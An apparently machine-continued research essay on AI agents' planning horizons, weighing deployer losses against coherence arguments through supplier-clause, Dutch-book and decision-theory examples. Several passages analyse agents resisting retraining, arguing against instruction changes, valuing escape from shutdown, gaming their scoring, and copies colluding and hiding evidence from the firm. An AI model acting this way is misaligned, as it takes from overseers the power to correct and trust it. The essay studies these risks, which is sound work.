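An agent's long-term goal can also persist after the firm's instructions change. Suppose a firm tells its agent to keep packaging cheap for the next five years, and the agent signs a five-year contract with a minimum spend of 500 a month. If the firm stops selling boxed goods after two years, it still owes 18,000 for the remaining three. An agent still pursuing cheap packaging might also argue against the change or try to delay it. An agent with a one-month horizon would start the next month with new instructions, and a limit on commitments would have prevented the contract.

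These drawbacks may be worth accepting for a firm whose suppliers keep inventing new tricks, but it is hard to see why a firm would accept them just to guard against the surcharge clause. In the earlier example, a developer had to charge each of its 1,000 customers 400 to pay for training a longer-horizon agent, while the firm could get the same protection by adding one line to its monthly scoring.

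### How long a horizon a deployer would want

If a firm wants to lengthen its agent's horizon, the first few months added bring most of the benefit. If each surcharge falls due a month after signing, scoring the agent every n months leaves a loss of 600/n a year. The loss is 200 a year with quarterly scoring and 50 with yearly scoring. Scoring every five years instead of every year saves only another 40 a year.

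Suppliers can respond by delaying the bill. If the 150 falls due after thirteen months, an agent scored yearly will sign every month, and the firm is back to losing 600 for each year of clauses, ignoring interest. The agent's horizon therefore has to be about as long as the period over which it can commit the firm. The firm can instead shorten that period by forbidding payments due more than a month after signing, which brings the loss back down to 50 and requires less foresight from the agent.

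The right horizon for an agent is its deployer's own, because a longer one would make the agent spend the deployer's money on years the deployer doesn't care about. Suppose a shop owner will retire and close the shop in December. In January, her agent can spend 1,000 on a loyalty scheme that will bring in 300 a year for five years. An agent with a five-year horizon would count a gain of 500 and buy the scheme, but the owner would collect only 300 before closing and lose 700. If she planned to sell the shop instead, her own horizon would still be the right one for the agent, but she might want the scheme because a buyer would pay more for a business with loyal customers.

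This limit applies to profits more than to harm. Carlsmith observes that developers already train models to refuse to help build a bomb even if it won't go off for a decade, and that people don't want an AI to poison the next century's drinking water while completing a short task. A shop owner about to retire would presumably agree. A firm rule against such actions would cover the cases people can foresee, so she doesn't need an agent that plans for the next century.

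Safety researchers would set the limit differently. Lindner suggests letting an agent optimise over the longest step in which it couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. A deployer deciding how far ahead its purchasing agent should look has little reason to consider those risks. A developer that sells the same model to a bakery and a pension fund may also find it easiest to build for the pension fund's longer horizon. The bakery would then get an agent that looks decades further ahead than ordering flour requires.

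## Whether the agent's own coherence would lengthen its horizon, and how the two routes compare

Deployers might want longer-horizon agents to protect their own money. The better-known argument for expecting long horizons doesn't depend on what deployers want. According to this argument, a capable AI system would remove any flaw that lets others exploit it, and a system without such flaws would consistently pursue some goal, including through long-term plans. Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it in 2015.

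### The coherence argument and its critics

The argument's conclusion is that advanced AI will act as if it maximises *expected utility*. An agent that does this gives every possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it weights these numbers by their probabilities and adds them up, then picks the action with the highest total. If only money mattered, a coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3.

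Decision theorists have proved that an agent behaves this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
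- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

Bales reconstructs the argument from three premises and argues that all three fail as they stand. *Exploitability* is the claim that if an agent breaks one of these axioms, anyone can lead it into a sure loss. *Avoidance* is the claim that advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way. *Informativeness* is the claim that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps predict what it will do.

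The argument from exploitability doesn't support the continuity axiom. An agent that would pay a penny to remove any risk of bankruptcy, whether 10% or one in a billion, violates the axiom. Its behavior looks odd, but each penny buys it a lower risk of bankruptcy, so nobody has led it into a sure loss.

Thornley goes further and denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. The relevant theorems derive expected utility maximisation from axioms, without reference to losses. The money-pump arguments for those axioms do appeal to losses, but they rest on assumptions that an AI system may not satisfy.

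His main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a fast delivery van and a large one, and a £50 difference in price wouldn't give it one. It swaps the fast van for the large one, then later pays £50 to swap back, which leaves it with its original van and £50 less. Thornley points out that a simple rule would protect the agent: it should never take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down the fast van when it was free, so it won't now pay £50 for the same van. Its preferences stay incomplete, and the rule never makes it act against them. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he leaves the question open.

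Avoidance is too strong partly because protecting against losses can be worse than bearing them, as with company boards that vote by majority. Bales adds that greater intelligence may make the axioms harder to satisfy. People break them, while many animals come close to satisfying them, perhaps because finer-grained preferences can conflict in more ways. Exact maximisation also becomes computationally intractable once an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, so capable systems could at most approximate it.

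Saying that an agent maximises some utility function is uninformative, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The shopper who paid three cents for three swaps and ended up with the same apple may have been money-pumped, or may have wanted an orange at the first step, a pear at the second and an apple at the third, and paid three cents to get them. To predict what an agent will do, we have to know what it cares about and when.

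In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence rules nothing out but defends the weaker claim that incoherence wastes things somebody values, which creates an incentive to remove the incoherence. This incentive can act on the agent itself, on the people or processes that make it, or through competition with more coherent agents.

In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by giving up everything except the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership included. One could invent a goal that these purchases serve, such as a taste for agreeing to offers. But if the assistant really wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and has weighed them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

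Grace guesses that agents reformed in this way will end up close to where they started but less conflicted. One that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls would probably settle on about twelve. It would then waste less and get more of what it wants, so she thinks the force also favours behaviour that looks goal-directed. She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is, and notes that people remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years under it.

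### Why the argument stalls on the horizon

Losing money counts against an agent's coherence only if the agent values the money at the time of the loss. The purchasing agent in January doesn't care what happens in February, so it loses nothing it values through the supplier's clause.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions an agent must meet to reform itself. It must be able to detect the flaw, face a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, respond to that chance by wanting to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. January's agent has no flaw to detect. Even if it could design its own successor, it would gain nothing in January by making the successor more far-sighted.

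Grace discusses a similar case. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, and faces no obvious internal pressure to change. But its owner may refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, then find that the agent bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday. This gives the owner a reason to change the agent, and is a small example of the argument from the deployer's losses. Grace treats this as closely related to internal pressure. AI Impacts is more doubtful that coherence adds anything here, since the owner already has a reason to want an agent that shares the owner's preferences.

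The clearest demonstration that the horizon is an assumption comes from a defence of coherence arguments. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, consider an agent that moves between states over a fixed number of steps, with no uncertainty about where each action leads. Only the state at the final time T has any value. The value of an earlier state is then the best final value that the agent can still reach from it:

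$$V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s').$$

An optimal agent always moves to a reachable state with the highest value, V. If it sometimes picks x over y and sometimes y over x, at the same step and with both available, then x and y must have equal value, and so must the final states they lead to. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when such inconsistencies link all the final states together, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if every final state is equally good, in which case its choices make no difference to how good the result is.

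Suppose a robot can move a crate to any of three rooms every minute but always leaves it where it is. If only the crate's position at noon matters, leaving it in room A is optimal only if A is at least as good as the other two rooms. The same applies to B and C, so always leaving the crate in place is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good.

The result depends on the agent getting no reward before noon. If every minute without lifting saves electricity and somebody values the saving, staying put may be the best choice. Wentworth and Lorell call the assumption "load-bearing", because if the earlier rewards can be chosen freely, any behaviour is optimal for some set of them. They conclude that coherence constrains an agent only to the extent that its goals are far from its present decision. If an incoherent system can still be described as maximising something, its objectives must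 be mostly short-range.

They argue that long-range aims imply coherence, but the coherence route to long horizons requires coherence to imply long-range aims. For an agent that wants cash on 31 January, signing the supplier's clause is optimal, because it leaves the firm 100 ahead on that date. A policy of signing every month is not optimal for any agent that wants more money on 31 December, because by then the firm is 450 behind with another 150 to pay. The theorem applies with either date as T. One reader also objected that assigning values to outcomes at the start assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove.

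An agent with a very short horizon can still be useful, too. Redwood Research describes a possible AI that optimises the return on each action instead of on the whole episode. It would behave like an ordinary reward-seeker in typical cases and be just as useful.

Becoming more coherent can change an agent's choices if it gives later months some weight but does so inconsistently. Suppose an agent sometimes pays 10 today to save 12 next month, which makes sense only if it gives next month's money at least 83% of the weight of today's. At other times it takes 10 today at a cost of 15 next month, which makes sense only at 67% or less. Together, the two deals leave it no better off today and 3 worse off next month, so it has its own reason to settle on one weight. Either 75% or 60% would be coherent, but at 75% it would refuse the supplier's clause, because 150 × 0.75 is more than 100, while at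 60% it would go on signing.

### Two people with one bank account

A defender of the coherence route might reply that we should judge the whole sequence of monthly agents. January's agent may not be at fault, but a firm's "purchasing agent", taken as a single system, looks irrational if it loses 600 a year.

Philosophers have debated the same move about beliefs. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a bettor considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrational beliefs. Some extend this to bets spread over time, where the bettor's beliefs change between bets. David Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991) challenged this extension with an example of bets against a married couple.

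Suppose a wife thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and her husband thinks 40%. A bookmaker sells her, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. He sells her husband, also for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. The couple pay $120 from their joint account and get back $100 whatever the weather, so they are certain to lose $20. Neither of them is irrational, since reasonable people can disagree about the weather. Christensen argues that a sure loss over time has exactly the same structure, with one person's earlier and later selves in place of the two spouses. If the couple's loss shows no irrationality, the one person's loss needn't either.

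Ordinary forgetting has the same effect. A person who is 99% sure she had porridge this morning may be only 50% sure in a year. Suppose a bookmaker sells her a ticket today for $99 that pays $100 if she had porridge. If he buys it back for $50 next year, he makes $49 with no risk.

The firm's monthly agents are like the couple, and the firm owns the joint account. The agents disagree about which month matters rather than about the weather, and they have even less reason to resolve their disagreement. Husband and wife both suffer when the account shrinks, so they might agree to consult each other before betting, but January's agent places no value on what is in the account in February.

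Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts that the two cases are equivalent but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares them to a computer science problem in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. A *Byzantine failure* happens when parts of a system produce conflicting values and nothing detects and corrects the conflict. Miller argues that such failures expose agents equally to Dutch books, sure losses over time and unresolvable disagreements with others, so there is no principled reason to count only Dutch books against ideal rationality. He adds that this ideal doesn't set a standard for humans.

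The monthly agents fit Miller's description only loosely, because none of them has malfunctioned. Even if he is right that the whole sequence is irrational, that gives no single agent a motive to change. In his account, a trusted checking process or a reliable procedure for reaching agreement prevents a fault from becoming a failure. The agents have no reason to set up either, but the firm could set up a check by asking its accountant to look at the whole year.

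### Agents that bind their later selves

An agent with a rolling horizon is an exception, because it can lose by its own standards. In the earlier example, such an agent paid 5 in January to swap a credit note paying 120 in March for one paying 100 in February, then paid 5 in February to swap back.

This agent has a reason to reform, but in January it most wants to make the first exchange and prevent the second. It could do this by signing a contract that imposes a penalty of 50 for changing back. February's agent would then compare 100 with 120 − 5 − 50 = 65 and decide not to change back. *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, an essay on conflicts between a person's present and future selves, calls this kind of measure coercion and traces the idea to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. Coercion works at the later self's expense, as in the essay's everyday example of someone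 who puts alarms on several devices so that tomorrow's self can't stay in bed.

| What the agent does | Result by January's count | What the firm ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the March note | 0 | 120 |
| Exchanges it and changes back | −10 | 110 |
| Exchanges it and blocks the change back | +95 | 95 |

The agent escapes the money pump by binding itself, but the binding costs the firm 25, whereas the pump cost it 10. An agent that could rewrite its own preferences would do something similar on a larger scale. To pass Lattimore and Hutter's test of time consistency, it would have to keep January's weights in fixed proportion, with January and February counting equally and every later month counting for nothing. It would then be coherent, but from March onwards it would be indifferent to everything.

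The firm gets a better result when the agent already cares about the months it neglects. The present-biased agent, for example, would welcome a rule against the clause, and the rule would only make it act on a goal horizon it already had.

### Whether daily copies would cooperate

Agents that care only about their own day might still act as if they looked further ahead, if each one helped the next. One participant in an online debate argued that a trading agent scored on each day's return would do this. A trader makes more today if yesterday's trader set up a profitable position, so a policy of setting up trades for tomorrow should earn a higher one-day return, averaged over a hundred days, than a policy of taking whatever profit is available that day. The owner could prevent this by using a different agent every day, but would lose the gains from coordination.

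The reply was that Tuesday's trader can use what Monday's trader left and prepare nothing for Wednesday. Monday's trader is gone and can't take its help back, and Wednesday's trader can't reward Tuesday's for preparing.

Carlsmith's daily gift, where each agent takes 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next, makes the disagreement precise. If all of them give, each one after the first gets 10, but an agent that receives a gift and then takes gets 11. One of the debaters proposed to score a policy x by comparing its own result with the best result that any policy m could get on a day that follows a long run of x:

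$$L^*(x) = L(x; x, x, \ldots) - \max_m L(m; x, x, \ldots).$$

Giving scores 10 − 11 = −1, and taking scores 1 − 1 = 0. Giving makes every agent after the first richer, but a newcomer can always do better by taking instead.

One debater proposed a way around this, in which each agent leaves a trap along with its gift. The trap costs the next agent 5 unless that agent leaves the same gift and trap. Breaking the chain then yields 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, less than the 10 from continuing it, so the policy scores 0 and can sustain itself. Some agent still has to start the chain, and it gains nothing by doing so. Both debaters thought an agent that can only trade shares would find such a trap hard to set. The debater who proposed it had in mind an AI with more options.

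Without traps, the outcome depends on the agent's decision theory. A causal decision theorist asks only what its action brings about. February's purchasing agent can't change what January's did, so it signs. An evidential decision theorist also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents have chosen. Let a be the probability that the previous agent signed, given that this one signs, and b the probability given that it refuses. Signing is worth 100 − 150a and refusing is worth −150b, so the agent refuses if

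$$a - b > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For the daily gift, a difference of more than a tenth is enough, and two copies of one model might well expect to be that similar. But once February's agent has seen in the accounts that January's agent signed, a and b are both 1, so it signs as well. It would refuse only if it followed the rule it would have chosen before looking. *Open Problems with Myopia* attributes this kind of cooperation to agents that use updateless or functional decision theory, which evaluate whole policies in roughly this way.

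Uncertainty about the date could have a similar effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* includes a variant of its button example in which pressing gives the agent one point now but takes ten points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those later agents won't press. This matters less for a purchasing agent, which can find the date on any invoice.

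The essay suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they always defect against their own copies and never doubt who they are. The commenter who expects current training to push reward-seeking agents towards defection also thinks it might be hard to keep them that way, because long-term values seem likely to prevail as an agent reasons at length. Agents that think about their own scores already exist. In November 2026, Redwood Research reported that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws in their scoring because this increases their score.

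If copies did cooperate, their effective horizon would grow while their goal horizon stayed at a day or a month. A deployer might get some protection without doing anything, since twelve cooperating agents would refuse the supplier's clause. But the agents would cooperate to raise their scores, which doesn't always make the firm money. January's agent might also hide evidence that would lead the firm to score February's agent more strictly.

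### The two routes case by case

The routes make different predictions depending on whether the agent is coherent and who bears the loss.

| Agent and loss | Which route predicts a longer horizon? | How long? | Who makes the change? | What could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent agent, deployer pays | Only the deployer route | About as long as the agent can commit the deployer's money | The deployer changes the scoring or switches agents, or the developer trains a new one | The deployer doesn't notice the loss or finds a cheaper remedy |
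| Coherent agent, someone else pays | Neither | No change | Nobody, unless users leave or the law moves the loss | The deployer may profit from the bad deals |
| Incoherent agent, deployer pays | The deployer route; the coherence route predicts more consistency | The deployer route: as in the first case. The coherence route: no further than the dates the agent already values | The deployer or developer, or the agent if it can bind or alter itself | A cheaper remedy, or an agent that fixes its short horizon in place |
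| Incoherent agent, someone else pays | At most the coherence route, by making the agent act on later dates it already values | No further than those dates | The agent | It may place no value on the other person's money, or may be unable to change itself |

The supplier's clause belongs in the first row and shows most clearly how the two routes differ, because the agent has nothing to correct but the firm loses 600 a year.

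The shopping agent that picked the subscription with the cheap first month belongs in the second row. It did exactly what the platform scored it on, and the user paid the extra $81. Neither route gives anyone who controls the agent much reason to change it.

In the third row, the two routes can have opposite effects. The agent with the credit note would like to lock in its January preferences, while its owner would like it to value March. The outcome depends on who can change the agent. Today that is normally the developer, or the deployer, which chooses the agent and how it is scored. A deployer that lets its agent sign penalty clauses also gives the agent some of that power.

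For the fourth row, suppose the rolling-horizon agent works for a platform and the credit note belongs to a user. The two exchanges cost the user 10, and the platform earns 0.20 if it takes a 2% cut of the fees. The agent has its own reason to stop only if it cares about the user's money, because the exchanges are a small gain for the platform.

These differences suggest how to tell which route is at work. If deployers' losses drive the change, longer horizons should appear first in agents that handle their deployer's own long-lived accounts, and later or never in shopping agents that spend other people's money. If coherence drives it, whose money is lost should matter little, and horizons should increase with agents' capability and their freedom to modify themselves. Growing demand for long tasks would complicate the comparison, since it could lengthen horizons in both groups.

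### From the deployer route to the coherence route

Deployers could also create the kind of agent that coherence arguments are about. Suppose a firm's losses lead it to give its agent a goal horizon of one calendar year. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then constrains what the agent does in March for the sake of December. If the agent rents storage, cancels it and rents it again at a higher price, it has wasted money that it values, and Grace's force gives it a reason to stop. Becoming more coherent would make the agent better at pursuing its goal for the year, but would not make it care about the following January. The improvement is useful if the goal is right and makes the agent more dangerous if the goal is wrong.

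With a rolling year, by contrast, the agent would in January value money only up to December. By November its window would reach into the next year, and it might spend 100 on advertising that brings in 150 in March. The previous January, it would have counted this only as a loss of 100, because the March revenue fell outside its window, so it would have been willing to pay almost 100 to prevent it. It might do this by making its current preferences hard to change, which could also obstruct a firm that wanted to retrain it. The monthly agent had no such motive, so the firm would have created it by lengthening the horizon this way.

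A constant monthly discount avoids the conflict. If the agent gives each month 90% of the weight of the month before, the ratio between the weights of any two dates never changes, so the agent is time-consistent. It also refuses the supplier's clause, because it values 150 next month at 135 today. But from the firm's point of view, the supplier can still exploit the agent. If the supplier delays the bill by four months, the agent values it at about 98 and accepts 100 for it. If the firm raised the monthly factor to 0.99 to stop this, the supplier would have to delay the bill by 41 months.

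That correction has a large effect on the agent's attitude to shutdown. In Saklakov's model, with a 1% risk of permanent shutdown each month, the value of removing the risk is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma}.$$

This comes to about 0.8 months' worth of reward at γ = 0.9 and about 50 months' worth at γ = 0.99. Both agents are coherent. By closing off the supplier's delayed bill, the firm would have made escaping shutdown worth about sixty times as much to its agent.
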